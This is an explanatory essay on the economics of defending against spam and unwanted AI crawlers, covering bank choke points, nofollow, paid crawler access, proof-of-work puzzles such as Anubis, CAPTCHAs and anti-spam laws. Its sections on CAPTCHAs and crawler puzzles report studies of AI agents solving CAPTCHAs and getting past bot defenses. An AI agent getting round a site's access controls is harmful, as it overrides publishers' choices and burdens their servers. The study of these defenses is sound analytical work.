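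### Why banks were a choke point and domains were not

A choke point is a resource that an abusive business needs, few suppliers offer, and is slow or costly to replace. Domains were also concentrated, with one Russian registrar, NauNet, accounting for almost 40% of those in the spam. But they weren't a choke point, because a seller who lost a domain there could easily buy another elsewhere.

| Resource | Possible suppliers | Replacement |
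|---|---|---|
| Domain | About 900 accredited registrars | Minutes, often for under $1 |
| Web server | Thousands of hosting firms and millions of hijacked computers | On demand, from about $30 a month |
| Account for card payments | Few banks willing to accept such sellers | Days or weeks, plus setup fees |

A seller that lost its account could also lose money it had already earned. The seller's bank has to cover disputed charges if the seller disappears, so it commonly holds back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. For a program with sales of $1 million a month, the bank would be holding roughly $300,000 to $600,000, which it may keep if it closes the account.

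Levchenko and colleagues kept making test purchases for four months after the main study. Many programs changed banks in that time, but only one new bank appeared. The researchers proposed that American banks refuse certain online payments to blacklisted banks. With a modest number of test purchases, defenders could update the blacklist faster than sellers could find new banks, which would reverse the defenders' usual disadvantage.

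### What complaints did to sellers

The card networks instead put pressure on sellers' banks. In mid-2011, Visa tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeits, and raised its fines. If a shop misused a company's brand, the company could make a test purchase and complain to Visa. Visa would then identify the shop's bank and tell it to act or face a fine.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 25 pharmacy programs and 15 pirated-software programs over two years. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. Sellers nearly always stopped using an account within a month of a complaint. The researchers then looked at the next purchase from the same program:

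| Next purchase after an account fell out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly pushed sellers to other banks, which could cost them more than $1 million in held-back revenue. The last row shows little evidence that complaints also drove more sellers out of business. The difference was larger for software, at 38% with complaints and 18% without, but only 16 software accounts had complaints, so chance could explain it. For pharmacies, the rate was lower with complaints, at 13% against 18%.

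The table also leaves out much of what complaints may have achieved. Every account in it had already fallen out of use, so it can't show how many would have stayed open without a complaint. And some purchases may have failed because the seller recognized the researchers rather than because it had lost its bank.

The software trade provides better evidence. In November 2011, a large software company began to complain about every program selling pirated copies of its products, and again whenever a program opened a new account. One program told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. A participant on a Russian forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the trade's name for pirated software), and reported a week later that all the programs had closed. A Latvian bank that handled some of this business had collapsed at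 about the same time, so the complaints may not have been the only cause of the closures. Two programs kept their banks by dropping the company's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse.

Pharmacies lasted longer, but their costs rose. In the comments under an article by Krebs on Security (2012), Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, wrote that pharmacy programs kept only 10–20% of their revenue and that the fees on new accounts had roughly doubled. Banks could charge such sellers 10% of revenue or more. A rise from 10% to 20% would take another $10 out of every $100 sale, at least half of the program's profit. Programs that lost card payments altogether tried checks, Western Union and Bitcoin, and Savage reported that their sales fell to about a tenth of what they had been.

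### The contest over test purchases

A complaint depends on a test purchase, because only a payment reveals which bank the shop uses. Sellers therefore tried to identify the test buyers. McCoy and colleagues found 14 pharmacy programs that sometimes phoned customers to confirm an order. Others demanded a photo ID or a prescription, rejected cards from particular banks, or accepted only existing customers. The researchers needed a supply of new names, phone numbers, internet addresses and cards to keep buying.

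These checks also drove away real customers. After one program began to require a photo ID, one affiliate complained that new customers had stopped buying, and another said that only about 10% of orders went through. If a completed order earns a spammer $50, each order placed is worth an average of $5 at that rate. A seller that makes itself hard to investigate may therefore remove most of its own affiliates' incentive.

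Sellers also hid what they were selling. Each card payment carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 almost 90% of the pharmacies' payments were coded correctly. By the last two months of the study, about 70% were coded as something else, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain.

Specialists later took over much of this work. Krebs on Security (2013) describes cheap underground services that screened orders for stolen cards and test buyers. McCoy explains in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* that payment middlemen shared blacklists of suspected testers. In 2018 Tian, Gaffigan, West and McCoy published a paper on these middlemen, who were also skilled at setting up shell companies and opening bank accounts for them. Jacob (2018) quotes McCoy's description of the middlemen, "Anything you try - they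 adapt to", in *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*.

The intervention had become an arms race, though defenders were better placed than in spam filtering. A successful test purchase costs a few tens of dollars, while the account it exposes can take weeks to replace.

Even when only a few banks handle the payments, that is of little use if nobody is willing to cut them off. *How Major Chinese Banks Help Sell Knock-Offs* (Michigan Public, 2016) reports that McCoy made more than 300 purchases for luxury brands and traced 97% of them to three large Chinese banks. The banks closed the sellers' accounts after complaints, but the sellers came back, often at the same bank. Visa's fines ran from $5,000 to $200,000, but McCoy said it couldn't push too hard because these banks also gave it access to a huge legitimate market. A small bank in Azerbaijan lacked that protection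 because it had no comparable market to offer.

The International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, an industry group, says its complaint program has ended more than 5,000 accounts and affected over 200,000 websites. That is about 40 websites per account, so ending accounts is much more efficient than pursuing sites one at a time. But the figures don't show how many of the sites found another account. Visa's *Driving fraud down in Asia Pacific* describes a further program against risky merchants, introduced in 2026, so the problem has not gone away.

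### Nofollow

In January 2005, Google and other search engines tried to take away the reward for leaving spam links in blog comments. Under the new scheme, blog software would add a tag to every link that a visitor posted:

```
<a href="http://example.com" rel="nofollow">cheap watches</a>
```

Readers could still click the link, but search engines would ignore it when they calculated rankings. This removed only part of the incentive, because comments on blogs that used the tag lost their ranking value but could still bring in valuable clicks.

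Spammers kept posting in large numbers. Niu, Wang and colleagues set up three open WordPress blogs in September 2005 for *A Quantitative Study of Forum Spamming Using Context-based Analysis*. In 339 days, the blogs received 41,100 comments, two of them legitimate. Most of the spam came after the researchers had stopped posting, and they concluded that the spammers mainly wanted better rankings rather than immediate visitors. WordPress had adopted nofollow by then. The researchers don't say whether the test blogs used it, but if they did, spammers were posting thousands of links that couldn't improve their rankings.

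It can make sense for spammers to post on blogs without checking whether they use the nofollow tag. Tim Starling, a developer of Wikipedia's software, warned at the outset that the tag would work well only if everyone used it, because spammers "couldn't be bothered checking" (The Signpost, *Nofollow tag*, 2005). Suppose that a link on a blog without the tag is worth one cent in ranking value, and that posting a link costs a thousandth of a cent. Spamming every blog then remains profitable until 99.9% of them use nofollow, even if nobody clicks the links.

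In *Blog Spam, and a 'nofollow' Post-Mortem* (jmason.ie, 2006), the programmer Justin Mason agreed with critics that the nofollow tag had no effect on the volume of spam. This was an impression, though, and a reader of the original criticism, Tweney's *Google's embarrassing mistake*, reasonably asked which studies had shown it. Spam might have grown even faster without the tag.

Mason had more success with a simple technical fix. His blog required commenters to type his first name and preview their comment, and only about one spam comment a week got through. Spammers could easily have written a program to do both, but it wasn't worth the trouble for one small blog, as it would have been if every blog had asked the same question.

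Wikipedia applies nofollow to all its links to outside websites, so a spammer doesn't have to check which pages use it. The links are still valuable for the traffic they bring. *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* (2021) counted 43 million clicks from the English edition to other sites in one month. Yet *Autonomous Link Spam Detection in Purely Collaborative Environments* described link spam there as an annoyance rather than a pervasive problem. Of 188,210 links that people added in early 2011, trusted users quickly reversed 1.5% with a tool meant for blatant abuse, though that figure doesn't include all the spam.

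Nofollow isn't the only reason for this, because Wikipedia's volunteers also remove bad links. *Link Spamming Wikipedia for Profit* found that existing spam reached few readers because of these removals, but estimated that spammers could profit by exploiting the delay before someone removes a link. None of these studies compares spam before and after nofollow, so the size of its effect is unknown.

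### Selling access to AI companies

A publisher can't make its articles worthless to AI companies without making them worthless to readers. But it can reduce what a company gains by evading a block, by offering to sell access. Suppose an article is worth $1 to an AI company. If the publisher refuses all access, getting past the block gains the company $1. If the publisher sells the article for one cent, getting past the block saves the company only one cent. A company that cares only about money will then buy if

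price < cost of evasion + expected legal cost.

The largest publishers negotiate their own licences. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, which owns the Journal, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for using OpenAI's products. In 2025, the Journal reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20–25 million a year.

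Pay-per-crawl is meant to let other publishers charge without negotiating. Cloudflare began a private trial in July 2025, in which a site's owner could let each crawler in free, block it or charge it a fixed price per request. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay receives the price and error code 402, "Payment Required". To accept the price, the crawler repeats the request with a line saying so, and Cloudflare delivers the page, collects the money and passes it on to the publisher. Crawlers must sign their requests cryptographically so that nobody else can run up charges in their name.

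Content marketplaces can instead charge AI companies based on how their products use the material. Microsoft announced one in February 2026, where publishers set their terms and are paid by use. Perplexity took a similar approach in 2025, when it set aside $42.5 million for publishers and promised them 80% of the revenue from a $5 monthly subscription.

### When a licence is cheaper than evasion

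This example uses an invented price of one cent per article, or $10 for 1,000 articles, and the earlier hypothetical evasion cost of a fiftieth of a cent per attempt.

| Publisher's block | Cost of evasion for 1,000 articles | Expected legal cost that makes the licence cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Stops 90% of attempts | $2 | More than $8 |
| Stops 99% of attempts | $20 | None needed |
| Stops 99%, but 20 customers share a reseller's copies | $1 each | More than $9 |

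An expected legal cost of $9 is less than a cent per article. A one-in-100,000 chance of having to pay $1,000 for each article would be enough to create that cost. A well-known company with a lot to lose may therefore prefer a licence even when evasion is easy. A reseller that nobody can identify has a legal cost close to zero, so evasion is its better option unless the block is very good.

The same comparison shows why publishers still need technical fixes. With no legal risk, a block that stops 90% of attempts lets publishers charge up to 0.2 cents per article, and one that stops 99% lets them charge up to 2 cents. But if resellers can spread their costs over many customers, the better block loses most of this advantage.

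A company can also use a free page instead of the article. If that page would serve almost as well, the publisher can charge only for the extra value of its article, however well its block works.

### Objections to paid access

Small publishers may earn very little. If five companies each fetch all 5,000 pages of a site once a month, the site earns $250 a month at one cent per page, or $50 at 0.2 cents. That might pay for the server but not for a writer. Small publishers can bargain together instead. Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in 2025 for stating terms that crawlers can read, has a collective that is meant to negotiate for its members, as music societies do for songwriters. This saves each site from negotiating alone, but it will raise prices only if losing all the members' pages would matter to AI companies.

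Another objection is that payments create new gatekeepers. Cloudflare would run both the blocks and the payments for many sites, and Microsoft runs a marketplace and also builds products that buy from it. The card networks show how much power such a position gives. Levchenko and colleagues acknowledged that the sales they wanted to stop might be legal where the banks were located, and that many spammers saw the campaign against them as Western protectionism. A publisher can depend less on any one gatekeeper by selling directly or through several marketplaces, provided that buyers also use more than one marketplace.

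Charging for machine access could also shut out researchers and archives that can't pay. Publishers can give them free access, as Cloudflare's system allows. But if an archive shares its copies with everyone, AI companies can get the pages there without paying, as they have with Common Crawl. To prevent this, the archive would have to restrict public access, which would defeat much of its purpose.

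Payment can create a new incentive problem. If publishers are paid for every page a crawler fetches, they have a reason to produce thousands of cheap machine-written pages, so buyers would need filters to avoid paying for junk. Paying only when an answer uses a page would make such pages less profitable, but it would give publishers another reason to manipulate the answers.

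## Ending a race by raising cost and complexity

When nobody can take away the payoff, defenders can still try to make each attempt cost more than it earns. One method is to put a price on every attempt, such as a fee or a computation. Another is complexity, meaning a defense so elaborate that getting past it takes specialist work. Most of that work is a one-off expense, so its weight depends on the number of attempts:

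cost per attempt = *c* + *K*/*n*

The average cost of an attempt is *c* + *K*/*n*, where *c* is the direct cost of an attempt, *K* is the one-off cost of finding a way through, and *n* is the number of attempts. If *K* is $10,000, someone who wants 10,000 pages pays an extra $1 for each, while a reseller collecting 100 million pays an extra hundredth of a cent. Complexity therefore stops small evaders but has little effect on large ones. Large defenders have the same advantage, because they can spread the cost of an elaborate filter over far more customers.

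### Puzzles for email senders

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each email. The recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. If each puzzle took ten seconds, the delay would hardly matter to someone writing to a friend, but a computer could send at most 8,640 messages a day.

The best-known version is Adam Back's Hashcash, from 1997. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable string of digits. The sender hashes the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number together, changing the number until the hash begins with enough zeros. Getting 20 binary zeros takes about a million tries (2²⁰) on average, while checking the answer takes one. Because the address is part of the puzzle, a spammer can't reuse a solution for another recipient.

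It is hard to choose how difficult the puzzle should be. *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) starts with a spammer who buys computers and pays about $1 a day to run each one. If the spammer earns 0.005 cents per message, each computer must send 20,000 messages a day to break even, so the puzzle must take more than 4.3 seconds to make spamming unprofitable. But puzzles would make spam scarcer, which might raise its price back to the 0.1 cents that spammers once charged. The puzzle would then have to take ten times as long.

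Spammers can also steal computing time by hijacking other people's machines. If a million hijacked machines sent all the spam, each would have to be limited to 250 messages a day to reduce spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email. The last row of the table gives the same calculation for ten million machines.

| Spammer's machines | Messages allowed per machine per day | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
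| Bought, at 0.005 cents per message | 20,000 | 4.3 seconds |
| Bought, at 0.1 cents per message | 2,000 | 43 seconds |
| One million hijacked | 250 | 346 seconds |
| Ten million hijacked | 25 | 58 minutes |

An average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so a limit of 250 leaves little room. People also send mail in bursts, which makes an hourly limit harder to stay under. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that only 1.6% would have exceeded the daily limit, but 13% would have exceeded the corresponding limit of 11 emails an hour. If spammers had ten million hijacked machines, the limit would have to be so low that even the average honest user would exceed it. According to CircleID, Dwork herself agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable.

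This calculation assumes that the puzzle alone must stop spam. If a filter already stopped 90% of spam, a 35-second puzzle would achieve the same result, and each machine could send 2,500 messages a day. Adam Back also used Hashcash alongside filters, as an optional way to reduce the number of legitimate messages they caught by mistake. CircleID also describes a proposal by Camp and Liu to give harder puzzles to senders without a good record, since a machine that suddenly starts sending mail is at least 95% likely to be sending spam.

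Laurie (2004) acknowledged in *Proof-of-work analysis* that giving easier puzzles to senders with good records might change the calculations, but said it would bring many complications. For example, somebody has to keep the records, and a spammer who hijacks a machine with a good record gets the easy puzzles.

### Puzzles for crawlers

Websites have revived the idea against AI crawlers. Xe Iaso released a program called Anubis in January 2025, after scrapers overloaded her own server. It makes a visitor's browser solve a Hashcash-style puzzle before the site loads. 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* reported nearly 200,000 downloads by that summer, and its users included UNESCO and GNOME, the Linux desktop project. K. Ryabitsev, who helps run the Linux kernel's websites, announced that they would adopt such puzzles too. He wrote that he hated the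 idea but that the alternatives, such as becoming locked into one vendor, were worse.

Anubis's default puzzle takes very little computing to solve. In *Anubis* (2025), Ormandy calculates that it takes about 65,000 tries, which a free cloud server can do in 1/32 of a second. One solution gives access to a site for a week. Ormandy guessed from the project's popularity that about 11,500 sites used Anubis, and calculated that the same server could gain access to all of them in six minutes. Even if a site required a new solution for every page, the server could solve the puzzles for a million pages in less than nine hours.

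A site can make the puzzle harder by requiring more zeros, but each additional zero multiplies the work by 16. With three more zeros, Ormandy's server would need about two minutes per solution, and an old phone might need much longer. Some mobile users had already reported waits of up to two minutes, according to Slashdot's summary of an Ars Technica report.

Laurie and Clayton's objection also applies to crawlers, and in one respect more strongly. A spammer had to solve many more puzzles than an honest sender, but a crawler needs only one solution per site per week, the same as a reader, and its operator usually has faster computers.

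Yet the same summary describes Anubis as effective at filtering out bots. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. In its experiment, 12 tools were sent to websites with different defenses. Anubis stopped the three simple programs that download pages without a browser, but let through every tool that ran one, including all six AI agents. Anubis therefore seems to work mainly by adding complexity, since a crawler's operator has to run browsers to get past it, and browsers take far more computing than plain downloads.

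That is the same kind of protection as the first-name question on Justin Mason's blog, and it weakens once enough sites use the same test. In 2025 a post by the code-hosting site Codeberg prompted a discussion thread titled *It seems like the AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis challenges*. The thread's title is weak evidence, but tests by Fayolle and colleagues show that solving the challenges requires nothing unusual.

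Another proposal, *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025), would make AI agents do some reasoning to get access. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) gives some idea of what this would cost, although its reading puzzles were designed to tell AI agents from simple scripts. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the puzzles correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (word fragments). At a hypothetical $1 per million tokens, each puzzle would cost about 0.16 cents, or $1,600 for a million pages. A scraper would notice that expense, but human readers would also notice having to work through a long passage before every article. The site would have to exempt people, which means it would need a way to recognize them.

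### The price of a CAPTCHA

CAPTCHAs are supposed to raise the cost of automated abuse, but a bot's operator can pay a person to solve them. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied the businesses that sell this service. The price fell from nearly $10 per thousand solutions in 2007 to $1 in 2009, so by then getting past a CAPTCHA cost a tenth of a cent.

How much such a tax matters depends on what each solved CAPTCHA is used for. In Rao and Reiley's example, sending a message costs 0.0006 cents. If a spammer sends 500 messages from each new email account, the sign-up CAPTCHA adds a bearable 0.0002 cents per message at the 2009 price. At the 2007 price, it would have added 0.002 cents, more than quadrupling the total.

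CAPTCHAs raise costs more for comment spam, because every link needs its own solution. In the earlier example, spamming every blog remained profitable until 99.9% of them used nofollow. With a CAPTCHA on each blog, it would stop being profitable once about 90% used nofollow.

Anybody can pass a CAPTCHA for a tenth of a cent, but the test still has a reasonable defense. Motoyama and colleagues, quoted in *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010), concluded only that it "adds friction to the attacker’s business model", so a site needs to use its more burdensome checks less often.

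### What AI can do with CAPTCHAs

AI models can now solve many CAPTCHAs, though results vary widely with the puzzle and the software around the model. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. People solved 94% of them, and three commercial models solved 49–69%. A small open model solved 11% before training and 72% after. Its low initial score was partly due to its often failing to press the submit button. On the four types that submit automatically, it averaged 57% before training.

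Some newer CAPTCHAs also judge how the visitor behaves. An agent may drag a slider to the right place and still fail because the movement or timing doesn't look human. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 passed between 27% and 80% of such tests, depending on the software that controlled it. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, passed 47% with the best software.

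Designers can still find puzzles that AI is bad at. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) presents a set that people passed 98.8% of the time and that the tested agents mostly failed. It is unclear how long such a gap lasts once somebody trains a model on the new puzzles, as Zhang and colleagues did with theirs.

Reports conflict on how well the strongest models solve CAPTCHAs. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) describes a restricted Claude model that took so long on a simple odd-one-out test that the test expired. He had also read unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of a game made of absurd CAPTCHAs.

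A site can try to widen a narrow gap between people and models by asking for several correct answers in a row. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, people answered correctly 94% of the time and the best commercial model 69%. If each answer is independent, a site that required three correct answers would pass 83% of people and 33% of the model's attempts. It would turn away about one person in six, and the model would need about three attempts on average to pass.

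AI solvers haven't always been cheap. One cited in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) cost $2.40 per 100 solutions, 24 times what human labor cost in 2009. The paper's own system uses a small, fast model for familiar images and a larger one for unfamiliar ones, and trains the small model on the larger one's answers. In a simulated year-long contest, the CAPTCHA's operator altered the images every month to defeat the small model, which recovered every time. The simulation covered only one family of image puzzles, but it suggests that the cost per solution falls with use.

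### Postage and attention bonds

Email postage would make senders pay money instead of using computing time. People whose mail is welcome would also pay a flat fee, so some economists prefer an attention bond, a small deposit that the recipient can keep if the message wasted their time.

Suppose the bond is 5 cents, and recipients keep it for half of all spam but only one in 200 wanted messages. A million spam messages would then cost the sender $25,000, against sales of $500 in the earlier example. Someone who sends 20 wanted emails a day would lose less than $2 a year. The cost gap between honest and dishonest senders is far wider than with puzzles, because recipients decide who pays.

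Rao and Reiley object that bonds would make hijacked accounts more valuable, because each account would have to hold money to pay for its bonds. A thief who hijacked an account holding $20 could send 400 messages to the thief's own addresses and keep every deposit. Schneier makes a related point in *Combating Spam*. Postage and puzzles push spammers to use other people's computers, and as long as those computers are insecure, their owners pay the postage and their machines solve the puzzles.

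A provider could protect individuals by limiting each account to $1 of forfeited bonds a day, but a thief with a million hijacked accounts could still take $1 million a day. Over a year, that exceeds the roughly $200 million that Rao and Reiley estimated for the whole spam business. Fraud checks would presumably catch much of this theft, but the scheme would then depend on filters again.

Recipients might also invite messages just to keep the deposits. A bond system is of little use until most people join, since few would refuse all mail from friends who hadn't joined.

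### Decoy pages

Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth can waste a crawler's effort in another way, by leading it to machine-written decoy pages once Cloudflare's software identifies it as a bot. At the earlier hypothetical price of a fiftieth of a cent per fetch, fetching 100 decoys for each real article would cost a scraper an extra 2 cents per article. The decoys could also make the collection less valuable, since the scraper would have to separate them from the real pages.

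A scraper can limit its losses by leaving a site after a set number of pages. The decoys also work only on visitors that the site has recognized as bots, so a crawler that passes for a reader never encounters them. Fayolle and colleagues left AI Labyrinth out of their tests because it doesn't aim to block bots, and there is no good independent measurement of how much it costs crawlers.

### Proving who sent a message or a request

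Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their email, make unsubscribing easy and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Google applies its bulk rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. For a sender of 5,000 messages, 15 complaints in a day reach the limit. Microsoft introduced similar rules in 2025.

Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. This is good evidence that senders complied, but not that they sent less spam, since spammers can authenticate domains too.

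The rules may still raise the spammer's costs, since complaints now count against a domain the spammer has to pay for. If a $1 domain lasts 100,000 messages, it adds 0.001 cents to each one, which more than doubles the cost of sending. If it lasts 10 million messages, the added cost is negligible. The effect therefore depends largely on how quickly providers act on complaints.

Websites are adopting a similar scheme for crawlers, called Web Bot Auth. A crawler signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a public key that the crawler's operator has registered. This stops other programs from getting in by calling themselves Googlebot. But a crawler can still leave its requests unsigned and pose as a person using Chrome.

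Xu and Li point out that a signature shows only who is responsible for a request. A company that registers an AI agent can use the same key for an ordinary script, and the site can't learn from the signature what will happen to the page afterwards. The main use of a signature is to let an honest operator build a reputation that a site can reward or withdraw. Nobody has yet shown that signing reduces unwanted crawling.

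### Who bears the cost

Honest users lose time to these defenses and sometimes fail them. Anubis locked Ormandy out of the Linux kernel's archives because he wasn't using a desktop browser. In the *CaptchaArena* tests, people failed 6% of the puzzles, so a site that showed one to 100,000 visitors would wrongly reject about 6,000 on their first try.

Disabled people are likely to fail CAPTCHAs more often than other visitors. A blind visitor can't solve a picture puzzle and needs an alternative, which gives bots a second way in. Tests that judge movement may create a new problem for people who have a tremor or who control the computer by keyboard or voice. A site that keeps up with AI by making its CAPTCHA harder therefore excludes some of these visitors before it excludes the best AI agents.

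The arms race can hurt archives and researchers in two ways. They run their own crawlers, which blocks meant for AI companies can also stop, and an honest archive won't disguise its crawler to get through. They also publish large collections that scrapers want. Kim and colleagues, who measured compliance with robots.txt, suggest that libraries and archives may be exceptional targets, and call for low-cost defenses.

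Small operators have trouble with complexity even when the price is low. A club that runs its own mail server has to set up authentication correctly or risk having its newsletter rejected. Unlike Google, which has a department for this, the club may have nobody who knows how to do it.

### How defenses favor large companies

A large mail provider also learns faster. Suppose that a filter needs 100 complaints to recognize a new spam campaign, and that one recipient in 1,000 complains. The campaign must then reach 100,000 inboxes before the filter reacts, which is 0.1% of the users at a provider with 100 million users but all of them at a provider with 100,000.

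Rao and Reiley report that the market share of the three largest webmail firms rose from 55% in 2006 to nearly 85% in 2012. They think spam is part of the reason, since better filtering attracts users, whose complaints improve the filter further. The Storm experiment partly supports this explanation, because the large providers blocked the botnet's spam far better than many small domains did.

That doesn't show how many people switched for this reason. In the same years, the large firms offered plenty of free storage, and Google tied Gmail to its Android phones and other services. Either could have attracted users even if spam had never existed. To separate the causes, we would need to know whether people left the providers with the worst filters sooner than they left similar providers with good ones. Spam plausibly contributed to the concentration, but without that comparison we can't tell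 how much.

Something similar may now be happening to websites, many of which already rely on Cloudflare. Xu and Li expect companies that see a lot of traffic to have an advantage in recognizing agents by their behavior, because the models that do this need large and varied data. In July 2026, Cloudflare announced that it would work with the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge on an open standard that lets visitors show they are not malicious without giving up their privacy (Luis A., 2026, *Cloudflare, Chrome, Firefox y Edge acabarán con los CAPTCHAs*). This could spare people many CAPTCHAs. It could also leave people who, like Ormandy, use an unusual browser with no accepted way to show they are not malicious, unless the standard lets independent developers take part on equal terms.

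## Ending a race by regulation

Spammers could hijack other people's computers to solve the puzzles and leave the owners to pay the postage. A fine or a prison sentence is harder to shift to someone else. It adds an expected penalty to the spammer's costs, equal to the chance of punishment multiplied by its size.

Regulation can also limit the terms a powerful company may impose, for instance by letting publishers refuse one use of their pages without giving up another.

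### Klensin's argument that law must come first

Klensin argued that society had to decide that spam was a problem, prohibit it, and enforce the prohibition "aggressively and consistently" before engineers could know which tools were worth building. This reverses the usual order, in which engineers build a technology and leave lawmakers to deal with the consequences.

His best example concerns the people who profit from spam. Most legal systems treated only the sending of spam as an offense, or had no such offense, and left the advertised shops alone. Engineers therefore had little reason to develop tools for tracing who had paid for the spam. The later campaign against spammers' banks fits this argument, since test purchases hurt spammers only because the card networks had rules to enforce.

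But Klensin went too far in calling technical countermeasures futile without such decisions. Filters made email usable for most people while the law accomplished little. Technical work can also show lawmakers where to act. Researchers had to measure the payments to discover that a few banks handled most of them.

### The CAN-SPAM Act

The American CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 took effect in January 2004. It allowed unsolicited advertising email as long as senders used truthful headers and subject lines, identified the message as an advertisement, gave a physical address, and stopped within ten business days if the recipient opted out. Sending spam through other people's computers without permission could bring a harsher sentence. The act also replaced state laws on spam, including one in California that would have required consent.

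Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, compared monthly figures from before and after the law, using about 2.07 million spam emails sent to bait addresses between 1998 and 2008. The law had no observable effect on the amount of spam. Compliance with two of the three requirements tested didn't change, and compliance with the third fell. Kigerl also cites a smaller study in which 14.3% of messages met the legal requirements six months after the law took effect, and 5.7% did two years later.

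The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act, was more positive. Mark (2005) reports in *FTC* that the agency told Congress that spam had begun to decrease, but admitted that better filters might have contributed more to the decrease than the act had.

Kigerl's data can't show whether the act improved ordinary marketing. Bait addresses don't belong to customers, so a shop that began to honor opt-out requests would not appear in the sample. Kigerl also acknowledges that the growth of the internet could have hidden a small effect on spam.

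But there are good reasons to expect a small effect. A person who sold counterfeit pills through hijacked computers was already breaking other laws, and one more offense mattered little if the chance of arrest stayed low. Obeying the new rules would also have meant reaching fewer people, because filters can easily delete messages labeled as advertisements.

Many spammers were also beyond the reach of American police. When a botnet sends spam, the internet address shows where the hijacked computer is, not where the spammer lives. So although Kigerl found no change in the number of messages from American addresses, the law may still have driven spammers abroad.

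Enforcement was weak even within the United States. According to an article published by the LSE (2015), the FTC lacked money, and internet providers had little reason to sue because recipients bore most of the cost of spam. However, trials and convictions did appear to deter spammers, according to the same article.

Kigerl cites an estimate that the authorities catch 5% of cybercriminals. At that rate, a fine has to be more than 20 times the gain to make the crime unprofitable. If the owners of the Storm botnet kept $1.75 million a year from pharmacy spam, as the earlier estimate suggests, the fine for a year's work would have to exceed $35 million, which few spammers could pay.

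### Canada's consent law

Under Canada's stricter rule, in force since July 2014, businesses generally need a person's consent before sending them commercial messages. The maximum penalties are C$1 million for individuals and C$10 million for businesses, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Horizontal Evaluation of Canada's Anti-Spam Legislation (CASL)* (2018).

The volume of spam sent from Canada fell by 37% after its anti-spam law took effect, according to figures from the security company Cloudmark in Michael Geist's *Study Reports Big Drop in Spam Following Canadian Anti-Spam Law Implementation* (2015). The government's evaluation repeats this figure but cautions against attributing the whole drop to the law, since internet providers were also blocking spam. Canada was home to seven of the world's 100 worst spamming organizations in 2014 and none by 2019,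 according to the same department's *Canada's anti-spam legislation*, but these counts don't show whether the organizations stopped spamming or moved elsewhere.

Canadians also received 29% less email of all kinds. Spam's share of it hardly changed, rising from 16.5% to 16.6%, as ITBusiness.ca reports. Together, these figures give a rough picture of what disappeared:

| For every 100 emails Canadians received before the law | Before | After |
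|---|---|---|
| Spam | 16.5 | 11.8 |
| Other email | 83.5 | 59.2 |
| Total | 100 | 71 |

For every spam message that disappeared, about five other emails did too. Cloudmark thinks many of these other emails were marketing messages sent without the consent the new law required. Recipients may not have missed them. The government's evaluation reports that complaints and unsubscribe requests became less common, which suggests that the remaining messages were more welcome.

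The evaluation also found that the authorities had acted mainly against unsolicited marketing and rarely against criminal operations. The law thus seems to have worked best on businesses that could be identified and located, and that had something to lose in Canada. More than half of the spam Canadians received came from the United States.

### The seizure of the Rustock botnet

On 16 March 2011, two US marshals arrived with computer forensics experts and a Microsoft lawyer at a Kansas City hosting company that housed servers controlling Rustock, then the world's most active spam botnet. Microsoft had persuaded a federal judge to let it seize hard drives and reroute internet addresses (Krebs on Security, 2011).

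After the Rustock takedown, global spam fell from about 52 billion to 33 billion messages a day within a week, according to eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011). ITPro's *The impact of the Rustock takedown* reports similar estimates from IBM and Symantec of a 35–40% drop.

Other botnets soon sent more spam, and the total for March was only about 2% lower than before. Rustock was still running for the first two weeks of March, but if spam had then stayed down by a third, the month's total should have fallen by much more than 2%.

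Yet the reduction lasted for at least a year. CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock* (2012) cites the security company Commtouch, which counted about 150 billion spam messages a day just before the seizure and 94 billion in the first quarter of 2012. The two companies' totals are too different to combine, but each shows a fall of about 37%. The seizure may not have been the only reason, since Visa tightened its rules on spammers' banks a few months later.

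By contrast, spam had returned to its old level about four months after the hosting company McColo went offline in 2008. Rustock's owners probably found it harder to recover because Microsoft controlled the addresses that infected computers tried to contact. People also cleaned up many of those computers. By June 2011, Microsoft detected the infection at about 703,000 internet addresses, down from 1.6 million in March.

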